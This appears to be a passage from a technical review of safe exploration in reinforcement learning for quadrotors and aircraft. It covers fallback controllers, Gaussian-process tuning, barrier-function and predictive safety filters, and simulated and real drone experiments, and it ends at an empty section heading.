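The drone in the ceiling example, half a metre below the ceiling and rising at 3 metres per second, is in a critical state. It can still stop if it brakes fully now, but not if it waits until the next decision.

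The fallback controller must lead the system from any critical state back to a safe one. A second component, the safety function, predicts the lowest reward the system would receive if it took a given action and then followed the fallback. If the prediction is above the threshold, the learner may try the action. Engineers can rarely write such a function in advance, so the learner estimates it from the data it has gathered.

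The learner also explores outwards in levels. The starting state is level 0, and a state discovered by trying a new action is one level higher than the state before it. The learner tries every action that the safety function accepts at one level before moving to the next, so it doesn't go far into unknown states too quickly.

Hans and colleagues tested the scheme on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also cause a humming that damages the combustion chamber. At each step the controller raises the fuel level by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it unchanged, and the humming is then multiplied by roughly twice the new fuel level. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 5, the reward is 2.3, about twice the average that the best policy earns. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6,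 which pushes the reward far below the threshold.

The fallback for this turbine was a single rule that raised the fuel if it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. With this rule, the learner explored a large part of the safe region without a fatal step and gathered data good enough to find the best policy. A second fallback, learned from 324 recorded steps, also kept the turbine safe. It was worse at recovering, so the safety function rejected actions earlier and the learner explored a smaller area.

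### Tuning a real quadrotor from one safe setting

Many drones fly with simple controllers whose behaviour depends on a few numbers, called gains. Engineers can usually find gains that keep the drone in the air, but finding good ones takes trial and error, and bad ones make the drone unstable. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) automated this search on a real drone using a modified version of SafeOpt, the tuning method whose confidence bands Fiedler and colleagues later criticised.

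The method needs no model of the drone's motion. It treats each flight as one measurement of an unknown function J, which gives the performance of a setting a (here, a pair of gains). A Gaussian process predicts J for settings that the drone has not yet flown, with a mean μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a). A setting counts as safe if even a pessimistic prediction is above a threshold:

μ(a) − β·σ(a) ≥ J_min

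Suppose the threshold is 0 and β is 2. A setting with a predicted performance of 6 and an uncertainty of 2 has a lower bound of 2, so the drone may try it. A more distant setting, with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, has a lower bound of −1, so the drone may not try it yet. If a flight with a nearby setting reduces that uncertainty to 2 and leaves the prediction at 5, the lower bound rises to 1 and the drone may try the more distant setting too. The safe region grows this way from the first setting, which engineers have to supply.

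The threshold has to be a little below the performance of that first setting. If the two were equal, any uncertainty about a neighbouring setting would put the lower bound on its performance below the threshold, and the region could never grow.

Before each flight, the algorithm picks out two kinds of safe setting:

- Possible winners, whose optimistic prediction, μ + βσ, is at least as high as the best pessimistic one.
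- Possible expanders, which would make at least one new setting count as safe if the flight went as well as the optimistic prediction.

It then flies whichever of these has the largest uncertainty. Testing the possible winners helps it find better performance, and testing the possible expanders helps it enlarge the safe region.

The tests used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, the hobby model that Gandhi and colleagues later flew into walls. The algorithm tuned two gains for movement along one horizontal axis. One set how strongly the drone reacted to position errors, and the other damped its speed. Separate controllers handled height, heading and the other horizontal axis. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and its score depended on how far it was from the target, how violently it moved and how large its commands were. Cameras around the room measured its motion.

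The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains, and Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included some that would certainly cause a crash. The algorithm started from a pair that was stable but slow to settle. The first few trials stayed close to this pair, the next ones spread out to enlarge the safe region, and later ones concentrated around the best gains. After 30 trials the drone moved quickly and smoothly to its target, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety test, would have begun with the pair whose performance was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

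This is good evidence from a real aircraft, but on a small problem. The learner adjusted only two parameters, compared with the thousands in a neural network. The trials were also short and the gains stayed fixed during each one, so the method had to assess each setting before take-off but did not need to recover the drone mid-flight.

A performance score is also an indirect measure of safety. A controller with high gains can follow a path closely on average but still overshoot far enough to hit something. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore treats safety separately from performance. Each safety limit gets its own unknown function, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, and a new setting has to pass the pessimistic test for all of them.

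With a chosen probability, the method provably never tries an unsafe setting and eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may not reach the best setting overall, because if a band of unsafe gains separates two regions of good gains, the drone will stay in the region where it started. The Gaussian process in this experiment was set up on the assumption that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter the performance completely, so a flight provided little information about gains much further away. The starting controller therefore affects what the drone can learn, as well as whether it survives the first flight.

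The proof assumes that β is calculated properly. In the flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2. They say this roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but not over the whole series.

The drone also needs known safe settings when conditions change. The 2016 method can tune a controller for several flying speeds, using data from one speed to assess gains at another. However, the proof requires at least one setting known to be safe at every speed the drone encounters. Without one, the algorithm has to stop for expert input, which is difficult in mid-air if the new condition is a gust or a shifted payload.

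### Keeping enough budget for the fallback

A neural network has too many parameters to tune one flight at a time, so newer methods supervise the network during the flight. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which uses a cost budget like that of a constrained Markov decision process. The learner starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which also serves as its fallback.

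At every step t, the exploring policy proposes an action a in state s. SOOPER lets the action through only if

C + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

C is the discounted cost so far in this episode, d is the budget, and γ is the discount factor. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the vehicle takes action a and then follows the fallback for the rest of the episode. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback acts instead.

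Suppose the budget is 1, γ is 0.99 and the vehicle has accumulated a cost of 0.3 after 50 steps, when γᵗ is 0.61. The learner may take an action with a forecast of 0.9, which brings the sum to 0.84, but the fallback takes over if the forecast is 1.3, because the sum would then be 1.09. Every earlier action passed the same test, so each left enough of the budget to cover the fallback's expected cost from then on.

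The forecast comes from a learned model of the vehicle's motion, in practice a group of neural networks. Where the networks' predictions differ, SOOPER treats the model as uncertain and adds a penalty to the forecast. Early in training the forecast is high, so the fallback acts often. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the fallback acts less often.

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. Whenever an action would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more reward itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule, the policy kept triggering the fallback and its costs stayed high. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain,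 which makes it explore.

The safety proof requires a learned model whose stated uncertainty always covers the truth, along with four further assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and are independent from one step to the next.
- Engineers know how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the cost can vary between neighbouring states.
- They know an upper limit on the norm of the unknown dynamics, which SafeOpt's guarantee also requires.
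- The fallback stays within the budget under every model of the vehicle that fits what engineers know at the start.

The proof also sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. For a vehicle with twelve state variables, γ = 0.99, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, one unit of model uncertainty would have to count as about 8,800 units of cost. With a weight that large, the fallback controller would almost always stay in control. Wendl and colleagues tune the weight in their experiments. On a simulated cart-pole, larger weights made the learner more reliable at staying within the budget but reduced its performance.

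SOOPER's real-world test used a remote-controlled race car, not an aircraft. The controller issued 60 commands a second and had to drive the car to a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the motors and the motion-capture system. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and the final policy earned roughly twice the fallback's reward. The result was similar when the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

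In simulation, SOOPER met the budget on all five tasks in the main comparison, including one with a walking humanoid. In another simulated task, Wendl and colleagues compared it with a method whose fallback was to brake. Braking also kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly because braking didn't guide it towards promising places to explore, as SOOPER's fallback did. For a drone, the equivalent of braking would be hovering in place.

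SOOPER would be harder to trust on an aircraft than on a car. The car's cost for touching a tyre depended on its kinetic energy, so a gentle bump used little of the budget, but a similar bump can bring down a drone. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost of each episode, discounted so that late collisions count for very little, whereas the experiments measured the cost without this discount. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning from one continuous run without resets to future work.

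### Searching for a way back in flight

A safe controller may not be available for an aircraft that has just been damaged, or for a new design whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology describe an algorithm designed to work without one in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2018). The algorithm, SHERPA, which the group first presented in 2015, searches for new escape manoeuvres during exploration.

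SHERPA needs two pieces of outside information. The first is an interval for each uncertain part of the dynamics, such as a drone acceleration between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s². The second is a warning signal that switches on when danger is within a certain distance. The signal doesn't have to identify the danger or its direction.

At each step the algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
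2. The intervals give the whole range of states to which the action could lead.
3. SHERPA searches for a short series of commands, called a backup, that would bring the vehicle from there close to a state it has already visited.
4. If the search finds a backup, the learner may take the action. Otherwise the algorithm rejects it.

Extreme commands tend to fail this test because they carry the vehicle far from the states it has already visited. The learner therefore avoids most extreme commands at first and can use more of them as its list of visited states grows.

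Returning to a previously visited state is a weaker safeguard than switching to a fallback controller that engineers have checked. The earlier visit shows only that the vehicle had not yet crashed when it reached that state. A drone flying straight at a wall, for example, passes through states from which it can no longer stop in time. Returning to a known state is safe in the long run if the vehicle can keep doing so, for instance by flying in a circle.

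In a simplified quadrotor simulation, SHERPA avoided the dangerous states. It was not enough for systems with more complex dynamics, so Mannucci and colleagues developed OptiSHERPA, which also scores actions for safety. They applied it to a simulated aircraft that had to control its altitude. They had already published a detailed test of such scores in 2016.

### Scoring commands by safety

The 2016 version of Mannucci and colleagues' method chooses the command that looks safest instead of searching for a complete way back. It divides the possible states into small cells. For their simulated quadrotor, they split each of four variables (two position coordinates, speed and heading) into 20 parts and used three pitch settings, which gave 480,000 cells. For each cell and action, they used the intervals in the dynamics to compute every cell the vehicle might reach in one step.

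During flight, the controller considers holding each action for three, four or five steps, and looks up all the cells where the vehicle might end up. It scores each set of cells, carries out the first step of the best option, and repeats the process.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring commands, one of which, the operative metric, uses the warning signal. A visited cell scores 1, a cell sensed to be safe 0, an unknown cell −100 and a possibly fatal cell −1,000,000. When the warning is on, every unknown cell within range counts as possibly fatal. A command's score is the average over all the cells the vehicle might reach. If one in ten is possibly fatal, the average is about −100,000, so the controller will choose almost any other command.

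The proximity metric, which is nearer to SHERPA's original idea, scores a command by how close it would bring the vehicle to a state it has already visited. It lowers the score further if the possible end states are widely spread. Variables that are hard to control, such as position, count more than variables the controller can change quickly, such as heading.

Mannucci and colleagues compared both metrics with random actions in two simulated tasks. In one, the quadrotor had to fly for 300 steps, or 150 seconds, in a room 10 metres square, and it received a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall. In the other, the aircraft had to fly for 600 steps, or 60 seconds, while staying within 24 metres of its starting altitude and avoiding a stall. Its elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, could be up to 5% more or less effective than expected.

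| Task | Choice of action | Runs completed | Shortest run (steps) | Average run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a room, 300 steps | Random | not given | not given | 19.3 |
| | Operative metric | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| | Proximity metric | 44% | 34 | 161 |
| Aircraft altitude, 600 steps | Random | not given | not given | 60 |
| | Operative metric | 15.7% | 58 | 154 |
| | Proximity metric | 22% | 129 | 350 |

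The operative metric's perfect record in the room is impressive given how uncertain the drone's dynamics were. The drone's true acceleration could be anywhere in a range whose maximum was 2.5 times its minimum. At the highest permitted speed of 1.2 metres per second and with the weakest possible braking, the drone would need 3 metres to stop, but it had only 2.5 metres of warning. It could still turn away from a wall in time, because even at the slowest possible turning rate its turning radius at that speed was about 1.5 metres. The controller mostly steered, and it reversed only where steering was unreliable, such as in a corner.

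### Why the aircraft lost height

The aircraft's dynamics were much better known than the quadrotor's, yet both metrics failed in most runs. The main difference was how long a command takes to affect the quantity that matters. An elevator deflection changes the pitch rate, then the angle between the wing and the airflow, then the direction of flight, and finally the altitude, each affecting the next. The drone's sideways motion in the previous section had the same structure, with four stages between the command and the position.

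The controller could not predict far enough ahead for this. In the aircraft task each step lasted 0.1 seconds, and the longest command lasted five steps, or half a second. At 91 metres per second and a descent angle of 2 degrees, the aircraft lost about 1.6 metres of altitude in half a second. Each cell was almost 2 metres high, so the predicted altitude was often still in the same cell. The altitude limit was 24 metres below the starting height, and for the first several seconds every prediction looked safe.

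In a typical run with the operative metric, the aircraft sank slowly and the controller did not correct the descent. Near the altitude limit, commands lasting half a second began to look unsafe, followed by shorter ones. After about 13.5 seconds no command looked safe, so the controller picked one at random and the run soon failed. A warning 9 metres above the limit did not solve the problem. At the same rate of descent, it would come nearly three seconds before the aircraft reached the limit, but the controller could consider only the next half-second.

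In the room, by contrast, the longest command covered 2.5 seconds, enough for the quadrotor to fly 3 metres at full speed. The planner could therefore predict a collision while the quadrotor still had time to turn.

Looking further ahead may not help, because the range of possible end states grows until nearly every command might lead to danger. If the quadrotor starts to accelerate, for example, its interval model puts the extra distance after 2.5 seconds between 0.75 and 1.9 metres. Dividing the states into cells adds further error, because every state in a cell inherits the transitions of all the others. A fallback controller is most useful here, because it lets the learner rely on a long manoeuvre that someone checked beforehand instead of predicting one from scratch.

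The proximity metric did somewhat better with the aircraft because it discouraged any drift from known altitudes. But it also led to some safe runs that explored almost nothing. If the quadrotor happened to begin with a steady turn, each lap brought it back to states it had visited, which earned the best possible score, so it circled until the end of the run. In other runs, it learned to pitch back and forth and kept doing so. One successful aircraft run stayed within 1 degree of level flight for the whole minute.

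Lim and colleagues also used circling as the fallback in their planner for a fixed-wing aircraft. The quadrotor learned to circle on its own but nothing prompted it to stop, whereas a planner with a fallback circles only when necessary and otherwise continues with its task. Mannucci and colleagues suggest combining the two metrics and adding something that encourages exploration.

### Learning fast enough to stay safe

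*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method for when a controller finds no safe command. The controller tries the command that might be safest, measures the result and updates its model before the vehicle has moved far.

Like Wang and colleagues, they combine a barrier function h with a Gaussian process, but theirs has to learn the effect of the commands as well. It gives a lower and an upper bound on dh/dt for each command, and the safety filter accepts a command only if

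lower bound on dh/dt ≥ −α·h + ε/2

where ε is an extra margin. Early on, the model is so uncertain that often no command passes. The method then applies the command with the highest upper bound on dh/dt for a very short time. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a learner has to find the best of several options by trying them.

Suppose dh/dt must be at least −0.2. The model predicts 0 ± 1 for command A and −0.5 ± 2 for command B. The lower bounds are −1 and −2.5, so neither command is certain to meet the requirement. The upper bounds are 1 and 1.5, and the method tries B because its upper bound is higher, even though its predicted value is lower. If B meets the requirement, the vehicle has found a safe command. If it doesn't, the measurement lowers B's upper bound and the method tries A next.

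The first choice may be wrong, as with the two untried commands in the earlier example. Capone and colleagues address this by keeping each wrong choice so brief that the vehicle survives many of them.

The safety proof is a race between movement and learning. The vehicle has to start well inside the safe set, and the margin ε makes the filter give up control while some distance remains. If h can fall by at most V per second and the model needs at most N measurements before the filter works everywhere, then all N have to fit into the time left before h reaches zero. The interval between measurements must satisfy

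Δt < ε / (2αVN)

(The published theorem has its version of this inequality reversed, but the proof requires a short interval.) With α = 2 per second and ε = 1 metre per second, the vehicle has 0.25 metres of room. If h can fall at 5 metres per second, that room lasts 0.05 seconds. If the model needs 500 measurements, the vehicle has to take them at a rate of 10,000 per second. Halving the margin ε halves the room and at least quadruples the bound on N, so the measurements have to come at least eight times as fast.

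A known barrier function thus replaces the fallback. Engineers must know that in every state some command keeps the vehicle safe with a margin of ε, though they don't have to specify which command. This is hard to guarantee for an aircraft whose response to its controls is unknown. The braking formula from the ceiling example would not meet the requirement, because at the edge of its safe region even full braking only keeps h constant. The simpler cap on climb speed could meet it. If the cap is 1.5 per second times the distance left to the ceiling, a drone in the 3-metre room never has to brake harder than 6.75 m/s², and gravity can slow it at 9.81 m/s². Engineers can choose such a cap only if they already know roughly how hard the drone can brake.

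The proof also requires a known limit on how fast the state can change, direct but noisy measurements of that change, and the same hard-to-derive bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics that SOOPER requires. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a small, easily controlled region and enlarging it as the model improves.

Two simulations tested the method, one of a car keeping its distance from the vehicle in front and one of a quadrotor near the ground. For the quadrotor, the model included how position follows from velocity but not how thrust and rotation commands affect the motion. The method also started with ten data points, used only to set up the Gaussian process. In the example run, the filter often found no safe command during about the first two seconds, but the drone never left the safe set. After that, the filter always found a safe command, and the drone hovered for the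 rest of the 50 seconds.

The simulated drone had abilities that no real drone has. It updated its commands every 10 microseconds, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 20 milliseconds for each calculation, which is 2,000 times as long. Real motors need far longer than 10 microseconds to change their thrust, so a measurement taken that soon after a command would mostly show the effect of earlier commands. The simulated drone's thrust limit was also about 1,500 times its weight.

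Capone and colleagues repeated both simulations 100 times from different starting points, at several measurement rates. At low rates, the vehicle sometimes left the safe set because it learned too slowly, but it did so less often than a vehicle that tried random commands whenever the filter found no safe one.

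## Can a safety filter protect a model-free learner while it trains?

A safety filter can keep a model-free learner within its limits during training if engineers give the filter a model. The policy still improves from reward alone. Only the filter uses the model, so engineers can change the learning algorithm or the reward without redesigning the filter. But the filter guarantees that the learner stays within its limits only if the filter's model, limits and error bounds are correct.

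Filters differ mainly in how they test a command. Some use a barrier function, some search for a short plan that ends safely, and others simulate what a fallback controller would do next.

### Correcting commands with a barrier function

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combine a model-free learner with a barrier function h. They write the motion over one time step as

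s(next) = f(s) + g(s)·a + d(s)

where s is the state and a is the command. The engineers' model supplies f and g and can be crude. A Gaussian process learns d, the part that the model misses, and gives a confidence band for it. At every step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts h one step ahead, using the worst value of d within the band.
3. If the prediction is at least (1 − η)·h(now), the command passes. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining margin a single step may use up.
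4. If not, the filter adds the smallest correction that meets this condition and respects the motor limits.

Finding that correction requires solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared quantity under linear constraints. A computer can do this quickly enough to repeat it at every step.

The drone under the 3-metre ceiling has its climb speed capped at 1.5 m/s for each metre left to the ceiling, so h = 1.5(3 − z) − v. At a height z of 2 metres and a climb speed v of 1.4 m/s, h is 0.1. With η = 0.1 and fifty decisions a second, h must be at least 0.09 after the next step. The drone rises 2.8 centimetres during that step, which alone would lower h to 0.058, so it must decelerate by at least 1.6 m/s². If the policy proposes to accelerate upwards at 3 m/s², the filter changes the command to −1.6 m/s². If an updraught of up to 0.5 m/s² is possible, the filter changes it to −2.1 m/s².

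When the motors cannot produce the required correction, the filter misses the condition by as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this shortfall never exceeds ε, h stays above −ε/η. With η = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 per step can let h fall to −0.1, which would put the drone almost 7 centimetres past its height limit.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The model's mass and length were both 40% too high. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training under either of two learning algorithms. Without it, the pendulum went far outside under both. At first the policy was poor, and the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the region, but by the end of training the filter made no corrections. The wrong mass and length make the model underestimate the effect of torque by almost two-thirds. That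 error depends on the command, which d(s) leaves out, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' quadrotor simulation.

In a second test, a simulated car had to keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours in traffic. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, but the filter still kept the car at a safe distance throughout. This protection depended on a valid barrier function, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption because such functions are hard to compute.

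### Searching for a path to a safe state

A predictive filter does not need a formula that separates recoverable states from doomed ones. It looks for a way to safety during the flight. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use a filter of this kind, based on model predictive control:

1. The filter takes the current state and the proposed command.
2. It searches for a sequence of commands, for example 20, whose first is as close as possible to the proposal.
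3. Around each predicted state, it draws the region that the real drone could reach given the largest error in the model. Every region has to lie within the limits.
4. The last region has to lie inside a terminal set, in which a known controller can keep the drone safe from then on.
5. The drone carries out the first command, and the filter repeats the search at the next step.

Once the filter has found one plan, it will have one at every later step, because it can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one command from the terminal controller. This argument fails if the model's error ever exceeds the assumed maximum.

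The length of the plan also matters. At fifty decisions a second, a plan of 20 commands covers 0.4 seconds. Suppose the terminal set under the ceiling contains only hovering states. A drone rising at 3 metres per second needs 0.31 seconds to stop, so a plan exists if there is enough room. At 5 metres per second it needs 0.51 seconds, so the filter finds no plan even at a height of 1 metre, although the drone could stop well below the ceiling. A longer plan or a larger terminal set would fix this, but would require more computing or more work beforehand.

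### Switching to a fallback

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search with a simulation. The filter computes where the proposed command would take the vehicle, then simulates the fallback controller from there for up to N steps. If the simulated fallback breaks no limits and reaches a set of states where it is known to be safe, the filter allows the proposed command. Otherwise, the fallback acts immediately.

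In the safety proof, the vehicle starts in a state from which the fallback works, and every accepted command leads to another such state. The fallback therefore still works when it takes over after a rejected command.

Bastani builds the fallback from two parts. A recovery policy brings the vehicle close to a state where it can stay at rest, such as hovering for a quadrotor, and a simple feedback controller then holds it there. Only the feedback controller needs a proof, which covers a small region around the resting state. Engineers can train the recovery policy with reinforcement learning, because if it fails in the simulation, the filter rejects the proposed command.

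In a simulated cart-pole test, a policy trained on runs of 200 steps was almost never safe in runs of 1,000 steps. With the filter, it stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was equally safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the small region proven safe. The policy had already finished training, so this did not test safe exploration, but the same check could run during learning. The method also requires exact, deterministic dynamics.

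The table compares what engineers have to supply. All three filters also need correct limits and an accurate estimate of the vehicle's state.

| Filter | What engineers must supply | What replaces an unsafe command |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A rough model, a confidence band for its error and a valid barrier function | The closest command that meets the barrier condition |
| Predictive | A model, its largest error per step, and a terminal set with a controller | The closest command that begins a safe plan |
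| Switching | An exact model, and a fallback with a region where it is proven safe | The fallback's command |

The choice affects how much the learner can explore. With the speed cap above, a drone climbing at 3 metres per second has to start slowing at a height of 1 metre. A switching filter whose fallback brakes fully would let it climb at that speed to about 2.5 metres. The learner would see more of the room, but a small error in the model would be enough to cause a collision.

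### How filtering changes what the learner learns

In the ceiling example, the filter changes every proposal above −1.6 m/s² to −1.6. Proposals of 0, 3 and 8 m/s² therefore produce the same flight and reward, so the learner cannot tell that 0 was closer to a safe command than 8 was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information "action aliasing".

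Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of connecting a filter to a learner and prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same for both. Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm stays unchanged and acts in a world where unsafe commands have no effect. Or they can make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate how each change in the proposed command would change the corrected one. This second approach takes more computation and requires a differentiable filter.

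Action aliasing affects the two designs differently. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, has to learn that a range of proposed actions are equally good. If the filter is part of the policy, the learning signal vanishes in the direction that the filter corrects, so nothing moves the policy back towards safe commands. In experiments, aliasing did more harm to learners with the filter inside the policy, but with suitable remedies they could match or outperform the others.

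When the filter corrects a command, engineers also have to choose whether to record the command the learner proposed or the one the vehicle carried out. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO learns only from its current policy's behaviour. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that it must record the proposed command, together with the result of the corrected one. An off-policy algorithm can learn from other controllers' data, so it may record the corrected command and treat the filter as an expert. The algorithm may need changes too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that correcting commands generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and that a simple alternative solves the problem.

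Cheng and colleagues wanted each update to start from the vehicle's real behaviour. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, improving the original proposal helps little. Their method adds all earlier corrections to the policy's next proposal. A second neural network learns the sum of these corrections so that the computer does not have to store every old policy. An error in this network cannot make the vehicle unsafe, because the filter still checks the final command.

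The most common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty for each correction from the reward:

r − α·‖proposed − executed‖²

For the proposals of 0, 3 and 8 m/s², the squared corrections are 2.6, 21 and 92, so the learner can tell them apart again. Unlike a collision penalty, this penalty also arrives before anything goes wrong. Its weight α needs tuning, because if it is very large, the learner avoids the limits even where flying close to them would help with the task.

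Training can also start each episode in a state that the filter accepts. A randomly drawn state may be within the limits and still be unrecoverable, so the training program can use the filter to check whether a safe plan exists from that state, and draw another if none does. This is easy in simulation, but a real drone would have to fly to each starting state.

If engineers add a filter only after training, the policy may keep outputting the same unsafe command while the filter keeps correcting it. The vehicle then jerks back and forth at the edge of the safe region. This behavior, called chattering, makes flight inefficient.

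### Filtered training for a Crazyflie

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested these changes with the Crazyflie 2.0, a very small research quadrotor. Their full method combined the predictive filter, the correction penalty and safe starting states. They compared it with standard PPO, with and without a fixed penalty for each violation.

In the first experiment, a simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so a policy that followed the path perfectly would break them. Standard training broke a limit in 82.8% of its steps, and the best violation penalty lowered this only to 67.0%. The full method broke a limit in about 0.22% of steps. In tests after training, with the filter on, no policy broke a limit. The full method reached a return of 214.1 out of a maximum of 250, compared with 210.3 for the best violation penalty and 200.2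 for standard training.

The filter made each training step about five times slower. Filtered learners with safe starting states reached a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as unfiltered learners, but used roughly twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps would be a clearer advantage on a real drone, where flight time costs more than computing. Constrained policy optimization and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer did not learn these tasks at all.

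The policies also came to depend on the filter. When the researchers removed it, the full method's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. With a correction penalty ten times as large, the average return stayed at 210.7, but the policy still broke limits. Standard policies, which had trained without a filter, had higher returns without it.

The second experiment ended with a real drone flying two laps of a figure-eight in 15 seconds, with limits on its horizontal position, speed and tilt. The policy output roll and pitch angles 25 times a second, another controller turned them into motor commands, and a motion-capture system measured the drone's position. Each policy flew five times with the filter on.

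| Training method | Training steps that broke a limit | Return in real flight (maximum 375) | Roughness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7% | 263.5 | 237 |
| Standard with violation penalty | 14.3% | 311.7 | 144 |
| Full method, α = 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 | 235 |
| Full method, α = 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 | 200 |
| Full method, α = 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 | 154 |

The simple violation penalty produced the smoothest flight and a return within 1.5% of the best result. The strongest correction penalty led to the fewest violations in training but a slightly lower return. Violation rates varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points for the 2.7% rate and 12.8 points for the 14.3% rate.

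All training took place in simulation. The percentages in the table refer to simulated violations, and only finished policies flew on the real Crazyflie. The researchers suggest that a filter could allow training directly on a physical drone, but they did not test this.

In theory the filter prevents all violations, but there are several reasons why some still occurred. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits, so the filter could exceed them, with a penalty, when it found no plan that met them all. They attribute the 0.22% in the first experiment to this softening. In the second, they also varied the simulated drone's dynamics and added noise to prepare the policies for real flight.

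The error bound may also have contributed. The largest measured difference between the model's prediction and the drone's motion was 0.1267. Because the data contained many outliers, the researchers set the bound at the average error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. The guarantee requires that errors never exceed the bound, and some measured errors did.

The effect of the penalty weight α supports this explanation. A perfect filter would prevent every violation whatever action the policy proposed, so α would not affect the violation rate. In the first experiment, where the model was very accurate, the rate was almost the same for every α. In the second, it fell from 11.9% to 2.7% as α increased, so part of the protection there must have come from policies that had learned to stay away from the limits.

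### Filtering during training or only afterwards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (Qi, Yang and Xia, 2024) compares using a filter during training with adding one at the end. Its barrier function is based on braking distance. If the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and is 40 cm outside the safety distance around an obstacle, it may approach at up to 2 m/s. To counter wind, the controller adds a small acceleration away from nearby obstacles. The proof still allows the drone to come slightly closer than the safety distance, by an amount that depends on how strong the disturbance is.

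In simulation, the drone had to follow a figure-eight with three small spheres close to the path. The researchers trained some policies with the filter on and others without obstacles, adding the filter only after training. The second method was quicker and converged more reliably, but the policies trained with the filter had no collisions during training and later followed the path more closely. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier collided repeatedly during training, and another algorithm with a multiplier failed to learn the task.

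Qi and colleagues then ran 20 simulated tests of the trained policies. The Lagrangian policy averaged about two collisions without disturbances and seven with them. The filtered policies collided only in tests that the researchers excluded as outliers. A 28-gram Crazyflie 2.1 also flew the course without a collision under both kinds of filtered policy, with and without a fan blowing at it. As in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiment, the real drone flew only policies that had finished training.

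### CALOS: limiting tilt and rotation together

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, present a filter fast enough to run on thousands of simulated quadrotors at once. It limits roll and pitch to 60 degrees. It also requires an energy-like quantity V, which combines tilt error with rotation speed, to shrink at a minimum rate:

dV/dt ≤ −cV

This gives five linear conditions on three torques. At most three of the conditions can determine the answer at once, so the filter can check all 26 combinations and pick the torque closest to the proposal. The filter leaves the total thrust unchanged. The calculation assumes that the drone's inertia is known and that torque affects rotation linearly. The filter protects only the drone's attitude, so it would not stop a level drone from flying into a wall.

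Cesareo and colleagues trained PPO with 4,096 simulated drones in parallel, for about a billion steps. On the training path, the average sideways error was 6.9 centimetres for the policy trained with the filter and 15.7 for the one trained without it. Roll stayed within its limit in every test that began on the path. When the filter was removed after training, the error was 6.7 centimetres, so the policy's accuracy did not depend on the filter. They conclude that filtering made learning faster, but they do not report how many violations occurred during training.

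Tests that began far from the path were harder. Roll reached 99.9 degrees with the exact filter and 71.5 with a faster approximation, compared with 116.9 for PPO alone. A simpler filter with only the tilt limits kept roll to 68.7 degrees. The exact filter found a torque that met all its conditions at every step, so a lack of safe commands cannot explain the violations. The cause could be that these conditions omit the motors' torque limits, or that they use an approximate prediction of tilt one step ahead.

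The researchers also tried applying the tilt and energy conditions one after the other, and found that two filters that each make sense alone can be dangerous in sequence. The energy step met its condition by scaling down the torque, almost to zero when the drone was far from its path and needed the most control. The drone then rolled to 175 degrees, almost upside down.

### A learned correction for a fixed-wing aircraft

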